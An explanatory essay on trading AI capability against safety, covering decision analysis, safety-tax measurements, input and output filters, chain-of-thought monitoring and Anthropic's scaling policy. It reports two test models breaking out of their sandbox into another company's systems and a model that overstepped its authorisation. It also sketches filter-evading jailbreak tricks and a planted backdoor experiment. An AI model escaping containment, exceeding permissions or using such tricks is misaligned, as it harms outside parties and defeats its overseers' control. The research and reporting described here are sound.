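# Weighing AI capability gains against safety measures when stakeholders disagree

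## What is being weighed, and over what do people disagree?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence repeatedly have to decide how much capability, speed or access to give up for safety. Each time a developer has a model (a trained AI system), it must decide what to do with it next. The developer can train the model further, release it to everyone, offer it only to selected customers, hold it back for weeks or months, or add safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests. It can also use the model internally without releasing it. Outsiders know much less about how developers decide on internal use, although Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that the most advanced systems are often used internally first.

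A capability gain is any benefit that a more able, faster or more widely available AI system brings to its users, its developer or society. A safety measure is anything that lowers the chance or severity of harm, including filters, restricted access, further testing, delay, and the decision not to build a system. Capability and safety do not always conflict, and how much a given safeguard reduces capability should be measured rather than assumed. They clearly conflicted, however, in two decisions from the autumn of 2026.

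In late September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between a model's staying within the scope of its task and its "avoiding laziness" when it meets obstacles. A model that gives up at the first error message is not much use to a programmer, but one that never gives up may look for ways to do things it isn't permitted to do. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but it fell short of OpenAI's standards for staying within its authorization and telling the user what it had done. The gain and the danger seem to come from the same trait, persistence, so OpenAI could not simply remove the danger and keep the gain.

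Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced a different sort of conflict in November. It delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the company wanted the time to tighten its security and improve alignment, the match between what a model does and what people intend. Nothing about the future model itself forced the delay. The company gave up time in a field where, by its chief executive's account, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It also gave up labour by moving technical employees to safety, security and alignment projects, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

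A stakeholder is a person or group that takes part in such a decision or bears its consequences. Inside the company, product staff are responsible for what customers get, safety staff for what might go wrong, and the board for both. Outside it, the stakeholders include investors, users and governments. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes its prospectus as warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The shares still rose 15.9% on the day Anthropic announced the delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought. Users want capable systems and suffer from their faults. Governments buy AI systems, regulate them, and worry about what other countries are building.

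Decisions about an AI system can also affect people and organisations that never use it. In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. Thompson (2025), in a set of training slides for wildlife managers titled *An Overview of Structured Decision Making for Natural Resources*, recommends asking both who can influence a decision and whom it influences. Hugging Face was affected by OpenAI's decisions about how to run its tests but had no say in them.

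Standards for managing AI risk already call for long lists of affected people. One example that Ziosi and colleagues cite, for self-driving cars, includes drivers, pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates. Such a list is harder to write for a general-purpose model, because the developer often cannot tell what effects the model will have or on whom. Ziosi and colleagues also find that methods for involving affected people in the planning are limited or little used.

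### Facts, values and authority

These people may disagree about the facts of a release, as when one engineer thinks criminals will probably use the model to break into company networks and another thinks they rarely will. They may disagree about values, as when two directors accept the same estimate of that risk, but one would give up three months of sales to avoid a single break-in and the other would not give up a week. Or they may disagree about authority, as when the company thinks the release is its own decision and a government thinks the company needs permission.

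Disagreements over estimates, priorities and control need different remedies. Suppose, with invented figures, that two colleagues would each delay a launch by a month to remove a risk of a serious incident, but only if the risk were at least 1 in 100. If one puts it at 1 in 20 and the other at 1 in 1,000, they will vote differently, and a good test of the model might help them agree. Now suppose instead that both put the risk at 1 in 100, but only one thinks removing it is worth a month's delay. No test of the model will help, because they already agree about everything a test could show. And if they are arguing over which of them runs the launch, better estimates and franker talk about priorities may not settle the argument.

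In the public argument of 2026, people disagree enormously about the facts. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", while Jensen Huang, who heads the chip company Nvidia, spoke of "doomsday narratives" and President Trump of a "hoax", as CBS News reported. People who take the danger seriously have a narrower factual dispute. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, holds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices by developers and governments can make the risks "very small". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even the best practice that Anthropic is aiming for "woefully inadequate". They differ less about current models than about whether careful engineering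 will still be enough for much more powerful ones, which tests on current models can only partly settle.

Values are harder to spot because people tend to state them as if they were conclusions from the facts. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he thinks it infeasible and partly because of AI's benefits and the need to keep authoritarian states from building it first. Someone could agree with all his probability estimates and still reject his conclusion because they care less about who builds AI first or more about an accident during its development. Some people also disagree about what counts as a gain. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). One reading of their proposal is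 that more capability is no longer a gain past some point.

Who should decide may be the least settled question. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, thinks the companies should manage any safety risks themselves. Amodei wants a federal law that sets a minimum and leaves states free to go further in most areas, though Washington is still divided over whether federal law should override state law. The executive branch has been acting without a settled statute. Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions* that the Trump administration's framework for AI models amounts to a de facto licensing system, and that outsiders could not tell which models it covered because the administration had not published it. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), a commentary on the suspension of one of Anthropic's models, concludes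 that American developers can lose a flagship product with little warning until Congress acts. Tech Trenches objects instead to the company's power, complaining that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough for training to begin, and that nobody outside can check the schedule.

Real disputes are not sorted in this way. *Making Decisions for Policy and Practice* (Cook, Burgman and colleagues, 2022), a guide for conservationists, warns that stakeholders with very different objectives and values may also dispute the facts. The same could happen with AI. Huang's company sells the chips that the boom depends on, and Anthropic has built its reputation on taking the danger seriously. These interests don't make either of them wrong, but they are reasons to ask for their estimates separately from their recommendations.

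People facing an unfamiliar trade-off often have no ready preference to report, according to psychological research reviewed in *Improving Environmental Decision Processes* (Gregory and McDaniels, 2005). They construct one on the spot, and irrelevant cues, such as an interviewer's unintended hints, can shape it. Few people have a considered view of how many weeks of delay one avoided cyberattack is worth. Some stakeholders who seem to disagree about values may therefore only be making different first guesses.

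### Decision analysis and the PrOACT steps

Decision analysis is a discipline for taking hard choices apart and putting them back together. Thompson's slides quote a common definition of it as "a formalization of common sense" for problems that are too complex to handle informally. Its roots, as *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* recounts, lie in mathematical work by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1947 and Leonard Savage in 1954. Roughly, they proved that a person whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions chooses as if by giving every possible outcome a probability and a utility (a number for how good the outcome is) and then picking the option with the highest expected utility. For an option $a$ with possible outcomes $o$:

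$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

The formula shows why people can disagree about facts without disagreeing about values, and vice versa. Factual disagreements are differences in $P$, the probability of each outcome if one chooses $a$, while disagreements about values are differences in $U$. The formula has no term for authority, because the theory starts from a single person who already has the power to choose.

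In his 1968 book *Decision Analysis*, Howard Raiffa turned this theory into a practical skill that could be taught, with tools such as decision trees and calculations of the value of further information. In 1976 he and Ralph Keeney extended it to choices with conflicting objectives. Gregory and McDaniels observe that the theory still offered little guidance on procedure, because it describes an ideal choice but not how a person should make one. In 1999 Raiffa, Keeney and John Hammond addressed that gap in *Smart Choices*, a book for general readers that leaves out most of the mathematics. Its core is a five-step procedure called PrOACT: problem, objectives, alternatives, consequences and trade-offs.

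Defining the *problem* means stating who is deciding what, by when and within which limits. Anthropic's problem in the autumn of 2026 might have been for its leadership to decide when to start training the next model, given the state of its security and the pace of its rivals. The *objectives* are what the decision makers want to achieve, and they deliberately come before the options. In the Christian Science Monitor's *A systematic approach to decisionmaking*, Keeney gives the example of someone who needs a weekend away and immediately proposes the regular spot, without asking whether the point is to relax, see the family or have some quiet. People who open a meeting with "do we launch in October or not?" make the same mistake. If they first say that they want customers to have a better programming assistant and no outside company to suffer a break-in, they may think of launching to a small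 group of customers.

*Alternatives* are the courses of action open to the decision maker. *Consequences* are the predicted results of each alternative for each objective. When no alternative does best on every objective, someone must make *trade-offs* by deciding how much of one objective to give up for another. Thompson adds that decision makers should return to earlier steps as they learn more, check whether changing an uncertain input would change the choice, and monitor the outcome.

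The procedure separates the debate about consequences, which experts can have without agreeing on what matters, from the debate about objectives and trade-offs, which stakeholders can have without judging the science. The first step covers who decides.

Environmental managers adopted these methods under the name structured decision making. Gregory's *Structured Decision Making* (2011) presents it as a way to help people think through choices with "uncertain science, diverse stakeholders" and hard trade-offs. Thompson's teaching case shows why these methods appeal. The US Bureau of Reclamation wanted to help the humpback chub, a fish of the Little Colorado River, recover over five years, and had to decide what to do about invasive trout. Biologists can study how badly the trout harm the chub, but their findings can't settle the objection of local Native American tribes, who have sacred sites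 in the area and oppose the taking of life. The decision also involved costs, anglers and the local economy.

In group work of this kind, as Gregory and McDaniels describe it, the people whom the decision may affect say what matters to them, technical experts describe the likely consequences and how uncertain they are, and the participants then weigh the objectives against each other. Policy makers receive the result as a recommendation, which need not be a consensus. *Decision Aiding, Not Dispute Resolution* (Gregory, McDaniels and Fields, 2001), a study of a hydroelectric facility on the Alouette River in British Columbia, distinguishes helping people make a decision from resolving their dispute.

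The evidence that decision analysis works for groups is thinner than its popularity might suggest. Gregory and McDaniels recommend it based on their own experience, and acknowledge that researchers had made few empirical comparisons between ways of running such deliberations. Gregory (2002), in *Incorporating Value Trade-offs into Community-Based Environmental Risk Decisions*, concedes that most efforts to involve communities in environmental risk policy are better known for their failings than their successes. He was arguing for a better way to involve communities, but his remark suggests that bringing stakeholders together achieves little by itself.

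Thompson lists a single decision-making body among the circumstances in which structured decision making is appropriate. Several decision makers can share the procedure if they are willing to work towards joint aims, but the slides label cases where they compete with each other "not SDM". A developer can still run PrOACT on its own choices and treat its rivals' reactions as part of the consequences. It cannot use the method to settle how fast the whole industry should move, or whether Washington may suspend its product. For that, the companies and governments would first have to accept a common procedure, and the disputes over licensing and state law suggest that they have not.

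### Whether the methods carry over to AI

Even within one company, it is not clear which technique to use. The review by Ziosi and colleagues covers each stage of managing risk from frontier AI, their term for general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. They separate two easily confused questions: whether a risk is low enough to accept, and which course to take, such as deployment, delay, restriction or further safeguards, when each has harms and benefits. For example, a model's risk may be acceptable in January, but it may still be better to release the model in March.

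Established risk management offers several methods for choosing between courses of action. Cost-benefit analysis adds up expected gains and losses. Decision trees lay out a sequence of choices and their possible results. Multi-criteria methods weight several objectives and compare options on all of them. Robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risk, tests options against many possible futures. It is meant for deep uncertainty, where the parties do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues find the suitability of these techniques for frontier AI "largely untested and highly context-dependent". Some developers' safety policies mention weighing benefits against risks, but only briefly.

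"Untested" means that evidence is missing, not that the techniques have been shown to fail. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed literature and ran no trials. They have more definite doubts about cost-benefit analysis, which they call poorly suited to safety-critical settings with high uncertainty, and weak on public goods and on harms that are hard to quantify. Those harms are central to the argument over AI, so cost-benefit analysis, the most familiar technique, is also one of the more doubtful ones here.

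They therefore list as an open problem which approaches can support trade-offs between competing objectives in frontier AI when uncertainty is high and many effects are hard to quantify. They class this as a mismatch between frontier AI and traditional risk management, not a lack of scientific consensus or a failure to apply methods everyone accepts. They assign the work to developers' safety and policy teams, researchers in decision theory and applied ethics, and specialists in organisational risk.

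## How much capability do safety measures cost?

A developer has to give up capability to gain safety only when its current option is on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other available option does at least as well on both and better on one. If the option is below the frontier, the developer can improve both.

Suppose a company has three versions of a programming assistant and tests each on 100 ordinary tasks and 100 dangerous requests. Version A completes 80 of the tasks and helps with 20 of the dangerous requests. Version B completes 74 and helps with 8. Version C completes 70 and helps with 12. Nobody should pick C, because B is both more useful and safer (decision analysts call C a dominated option). Choosing between A and B is harder, because B completes 6 fewer tasks but helps with 12 fewer dangerous requests.

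Suppose the company's researchers find a better training method and build version D, which completes 79 tasks and helps with 5 dangerous requests. D beats B on both measures, so the frontier has moved outward. But A completes one more task than D, so a company that cared only about completed tasks would still choose A.

A company knows how capability trades off against safety only in the versions of a system it has built. If it has tried only a poorly designed safeguard, it may overestimate how much safety measures have to reduce capability.

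### Is a trade-off unavoidable?

Some people who work on AI safety think a trade-off will always remain, because a safety measure rules something out. Let $X$ be everything a system could do, $S$ the part of it that is safe, and $f(x)$ how well the task goes if the system does $x$. Then

$$\max_{x \in S} f(x) \le \max_{x \in X} f(x)$$

Limiting a system to safe actions can't improve the best action available to it. A system works more slowly if it must wait for a person to approve its plans, and it can do less without internet access. Testing uses staff and computers that could be training the next model. Some testing makes the model more useful by showing the developer what is broken, but a developer who cared only about capability would stop testing sooner.

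The argument is sound, but it allows the best possible safe system to be as capable as the best possible system, and it doesn't establish the size of any gap. It also compares the best possible systems, whereas developers choose among systems they know how to build.

People on the other side of the dispute emphasise that research can move the frontier. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a deeper understanding of models "relaxes the safety-innovation tradeoff". They want the law to require leading developers to publish small "analog" versions of their largest models, so that outsiders can develop safety techniques on them. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) would cost about $93,000, or roughly 0.1% of the cost of training the large model. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which researchers suppressed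 a planted backdoor in a model with half a billion parameters, then transferred the fix to models with 1.5 and 3 billion. The backdoor's success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 5%. That is encouraging, but 3 billion parameters is still small, and they sketch the frontier moving outward but don't measure it. All four authors work at the AI company Martian.

A related argument is that safety makes adoption possible. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that the company's policy lets it deploy models with dangerous abilities if safeguards reduce the risks to acceptable levels. If such a model can be released only with a filter, users get less than they would from an unfiltered release, but much more than if the model were shelved.

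These positions are compatible. In the invented example, D is a large improvement on B, but A still completes one more task than D. The size of the remaining gap matters to anyone choosing a safeguard, and it varies a lot from one safeguard to another.

### Safety training

Researchers use "safety tax" for the ability a model loses when its developer trains it to behave safely. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to avoid the loss, defines it precisely. If $J_r(\theta_0)$ is the model's reasoning performance before safety training and $J_r(\theta)$ its performance afterwards, the tax amounts to

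$$\max\{0,\; J_r(\theta_0) - J_r(\theta)\}$$

The tax can be zero under this definition. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines it as something that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which rules out a zero tax by definition.

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the capability loss in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers' main test model was s1.1-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters. They trained it for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. The DirectRefusal set of responses consisted of a short fixed thought and a refusal, while the SafeChain set contained long chains of reasoning. The researchers then averaged the model's accuracy on three math and science tests, and had an automated judge count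 how many of 1,000 new harmful questions the model answered harmfully.

| Version | Average reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, no safety training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |

None of the four versions beats another on both safety and accuracy, so choosing among them means trading one for the other. The trade-off also gets steeper. SafeChain lowers the rate of harmful answers by about 30 points and accuracy by 7. Switching from SafeChain to DirectRefusal lowers the harmful-answer rate by another 30 points but accuracy by 24 more, which leaves the model worse at reasoning than the one it was built from.

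In the same study, Huang and colleagues gave SafeChain training to another model, LIMO32B, which became less accurate and no safer. Its accuracy on a hard science test fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%, a change within the noise. With a third model, DeepSeek32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on the same test by only 1 point, though it also reduced harmful answers less than it had in s1.1-32B. The researchers guessed that DeepSeek32B lost so little accuracy because SafeChain's examples came from a related model and so resembled its own writing.

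*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) later tested a version of that guess by rewriting the safety examples to match the output of the model in training. Compared with plain training on the original examples, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for DirectRefusal and 21.2% for another dataset, while maintaining safety. The model lost more reasoning ability the further the examples were from its own style. These figures don't show that the safety tax has gone, because they don't compare the results with the model before safety training. They do suggest that much of the loss Huang and colleagues measured came from badly matched examples.

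It is less clear how much of the capability loss remains after such repairs. The 2025 survey concludes from earlier work that a slight drawback remains. Anthropic has since reported that Claude, working autonomously, found fixes for ten categories of alignment failure "without degrading capabilities", although the company was judging its own model's work on public benchmarks. Research seems to have recovered most of the large loss from safety training, but people still disagree about the small remainder.

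### Filters on questions and answers

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and filter its inputs and outputs. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" are smaller models that scan users' requests and Claude's replies, and block material that could help someone make weapons such as nerve agents. But filters also block some harmless requests and use extra computing power.

The first prototype was close to unusable. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Anthropic's announcement, reports that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on the company's website. An improved version brought refusals down to 1.74%. A narrower filter, aimed only at chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. That rise amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic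 acknowledges that it was not statistically significant.

An average over all users also doesn't show which users are affected most. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals for questions about chemistry. A chemistry student might run into the filter often, while someone planning a holiday probably never will.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) then compared four designs. The first was a rebuilt version of the original system, which checks questions and answers separately. The second, an "exchange classifier", reads each answer together with the question that led to it. The third runs a filter that needs little computation on all traffic and passes about 10% to a better one. The fourth also has two stages, but its first stage is a probe that needs little extra computation because it reads internal activity the model has already calculated.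 Hired attackers tried to break each system, and the researchers counted the attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost (rebuilt original = 100) | Live traffic refused (%) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt original | 100 | 0.073 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage | 27.8 | 0.036 | 0.0088 |
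| Final design | 3.5 | 0.050 | 0.0051 |

The final design beats the rebuilt original on all three measures, so it moves the frontier outward. However, it refuses 5 requests in 10,000, while the two-stage design refuses 3.6. Anthropic accepted slightly more refusals in exchange for using much less computing and, apparently, allowing fewer successful attacks. A trade-off remains on the new frontier, but it is much smaller than the one the company faced with its prototype.

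The published summary overstates the progress on refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures come from different filters on different samples of traffic. A rebuilt version of the original filter refused only 0.073%, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. The extra computing needed on top of running the model fell to roughly 1%, which is a much more impressive improvement.

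The safety column is the least reliable. The final design's rate is based on a single serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. A second would have doubled the rate to about 0.010 per thousand attempts and made the final design look less robust than the two-stage one. The team also changed the questions and the payments between rounds.

An attacker who gets past a filter may also get a less capable assistant. To get past the older system, people had to scatter a forbidden question through a long text or make the model answer in code. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such tricks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two results suggests that a cleverer trick might reduce accuracy less.

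### Refusals and safe completions

For years developers trained models either to answer fully or to refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, for the same details about igniting fireworks material from a distance in two different wordings. It answered the request that sounded like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one. This kind of training makes a model's response depend on phrasing, so it turns away honest people who word a request badly and helps dishonest people who disguise theirs.

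OpenAI's replacement, which it used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the apparent intent of the question. During training, each response $i$ gets a safety score $s_i$ and a helpfulness score $h_i$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

A seriously unsafe response gets no credit, however helpful it is, but a refusal can still get some if it includes an explanation and suggests a safe alternative.

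To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in which approach they used. Outside reviewers judged both models' answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the answers from the model trained with the new approach safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They also found the new approach's answer more helpful 53% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time. On these measures, the new approach improved both safety and helpfulness over refusal training.

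Automated grading did find a small loss of safety on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, which the researchers think involved less serious harms. Part of the automated gain in helpfulness also comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest possible mark and a refusal with useful alternatives a higher one. The training formula multiplies helpfulness by safety, so a little more of one can still make up for a little less of the other, although OpenAI says that its method maximises helpfulness within strict safety limits. With invented scores, a fully helpful answer with a minor violation ($h = 1$, $s = 0.7$) earns 0.7, while a perfectly safe but less helpful one ($h = 0.6$, $s = 1$) earns 0.6. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a later method, is more cautious. It aims to make the model's refusals more constructive without changing which requests it refuses.

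### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

The written steps of a reasoning model, its chain of thought, are useful for safety because another model can check them for signs of cheating or deception. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues score how well this works by multiplying the share of true cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. In almost every setting they studied, reading the chain of thought worked much better than watching only the model's actions and final answers.

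OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses the term "monitorability tax" for the extra computing power or forgone capability involved in making a model easier to monitor. For example, a company that plans to run a large model with little reasoning could instead run a smaller model that reasons for longer. The smaller model would have about the same capability and be easier to monitor, but it would take more computing power. If the company spent that extra power on longer reasoning by the large model, it would gain slightly more capability but less monitorability. Because the term covers both the extra computing and the forgone capability, anyone quoting a figure for the tax should check which one it measures.

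This trade-off fits the view that some sacrifice is unavoidable, at least for the models OpenAI tested. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and one was a clear outlier. OpenAI also ignored the time users spend waiting, which could matter more to them than the computing bill.

Other evidence suggests that there is no fixed trade-off between capability and safety. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds only a weak relationship between capability and monitorability, which is positive or negative depending on the model and subject. In one small model, training on instruction-following made the reasoning very readable but substantially reduced performance. In another, programming performance and monitorability improved together.

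Keeping models' reasoning readable could also require giving up more capability in the future. Today's models reason in words largely because words help them get the answer right, so developers get readable text with almost no loss of capability. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, warns that new designs which let models reason or communicate through internal signals could make monitoring much harder, and asks companies to publish evidence on how monitorability varies with design. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified training rewards as another way developers might lose monitorability. If an unreadable design turned out to be much more capable, a developer that stayed with readable reasoning would give up that whole advantage.

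### Delay

The effect of a delay is harder to measure, because nobody can release the same model to the same market in both October and December and compare the results. It also depends on what everyone else does in the meantime. For example, Anthropic paused for at least six weeks. If it had a three-month lead over a rival, six weeks would use up about half of it, but if the rival paused too, the lead would be unaffected. Users would wait longer in both cases.

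A better filter can recover requests that a worse one lost, but research can't recover the weeks lost to a delay. It can shorten the next delay by making tests faster or giving developers safeguards before they need them. Some of the work done during a pause may also improve the product. A model that stays within its instructions is safer and usually more useful, so some of the time attributed to safety may be ordinary development.

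### The missing half of the comparison

Most of these studies measure a safeguard's drawbacks more precisely than the harm it prevents. Anthropic can calculate the filter's computing costs from its own usage. To find out how much harm the filter prevented, Anthropic would need to know how many people would have tried to build a weapon with Claude's help, how many would have succeeded, and how many of those would have succeeded without Claude.

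Researchers therefore count harmful answers, which is easier than measuring harm, but the count can be a poor measure of harm. For example, one of the "harmful" questions Huang and colleagues use as an illustration is a request for a Spanish swear word. If a score weights all harmful answers equally, teaching a model not to swear could count as much as teaching it not to explain a poison.

Yuan and colleagues get somewhat closer by grading how harmful the failures are, which separates small mistakes from dangerous ones. On a set of 620 biology-related prompts, an automated grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, against 14.7% for GPT-5's reasoning version. However, the two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, and the grades still come from a model.

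When a company decides whether to use a safety measure, a 23.7% increase in computing costs appears in its budget, but the attacks the measure prevents don't. Unless someone deliberately estimates the harm those attacks would have caused, the company will tend to give more weight to the computing costs.

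## What rules do AI companies use to weigh benefit against risk?

The largest AI companies have written policies for deciding when a model is too dangerous to train or release. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later based regulation on these policies. The companies wrote them to address catastrophes, such as a biological weapons attack, and mostly deal with everyday harms separately.

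An AI company's policy can use a limit, which the company won't cross however useful the model is, or a comparison, which lets the company go ahead if the benefits justify the risks. Unlike a limit, a comparison requires an estimate of the benefits and some way to weigh a chance of mass death against better software. In 2026 Anthropic moved from a limit towards a comparison, and people who follow these policies closely still disagree about whether it should have.

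### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Under this rule, a model's usefulness could not make up for inadequate safeguards.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic aims to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". This is the language of cost-benefit analysis, applied to everyone's gains and losses and not only the shareholders', but the policy contains no method for adding them up.

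Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on what all the leading developers do, so none of them can control it alone. If one developer paused to build better safeguards while the others carried on with weak ones, the others would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

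The argument against pausing depends on how rivals would react, and on whether a careful company at the frontier prevents more harm than its own models add. If one leading company's pause made its rivals or a government more willing to slow down, pausing might be the safer choice.

The old policy was also hard to apply. It relied on capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger set safety measures, and Anthropic was finding it hard to tell whether a model had reached one. On the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than the company liked. It had struggled with precise rules before. In 2024 it admitted to finishing one set of tests three days late and leaving basic techniques out of others, and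 concluded that it needed more flexibility.

Version 3.4 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A model crosses the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic recommends that companies across the industry present a strong argument that such a model won't make even well-resourced attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require security at roughly the second-highest of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic's own commitment falls short of that recommendation. It promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses against simpler weapons, applied to more kinds of request.

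Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each type of threat, the company must estimate the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It must then explain "whether, and if so why" it believes the benefits justify the risks. These two requirements correspond to the consequences and trade-offs steps of the PrOACT procedure.

Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to say how much benefit would justify how much risk. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims to argue that the danger from misaligned models is under control, including that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that catastrophic harm from one hidden kind is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Readers can examine the evidence for these claims, but they can't work out how much worse the risk would have to be before Anthropic stopped, because the policy contains no number to compare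 it with.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and any resulting plans for training or deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust, an independent body, can elect a majority of the board, according to *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026), and the company's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Public investors therefore have little say over whether the company puts safety ahead of profit.

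The board and the Trust must explicitly approve a Risk Report only if a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. In such an argument, Anthropic claims that its own systems look less risky given the risks that other companies' systems pose anyway. The extra check is sensible because this is the easiest argument to abuse. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy, which presumably includes deciding whether the argument played a "major" role. One of the two people whose power the check limits may therefore decide whether it applies.

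Other people can object but cannot block decisions. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and staff can report violations anonymously. Anthropic must commission a public or private review by outside experts with no financial interest in the company if the Trust requests one. It must also commission a review, and ask the experts to publish their findings, if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that an outside safety researcher would need. About once a year, Anthropic hires a third party to check whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

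### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, depending on what its competitors are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model or will imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
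| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt for a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying |

The table leaves out the situation that Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy, in which it has no clear lead and at least one competitor is careless. In that situation, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing". The policy is firmest when Anthropic is far ahead and so could pause without losing its position.

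Both promises to delay also apply only to highly capable models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so progress is ninefold. At double the pace, one year would bring two years' progress, or 81-fold.

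In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second test depends on the actual pace of progress. Suppose AI tools greatly speed up research while a shortage of chips slows it down by the same amount. Progress would stay ninefold and the test would not be met, even though AI might by then be doing much of the research. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend is a strong reason to expect more of the same. It also admits that the threshold has been hard to define.

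### The dispute over version 3

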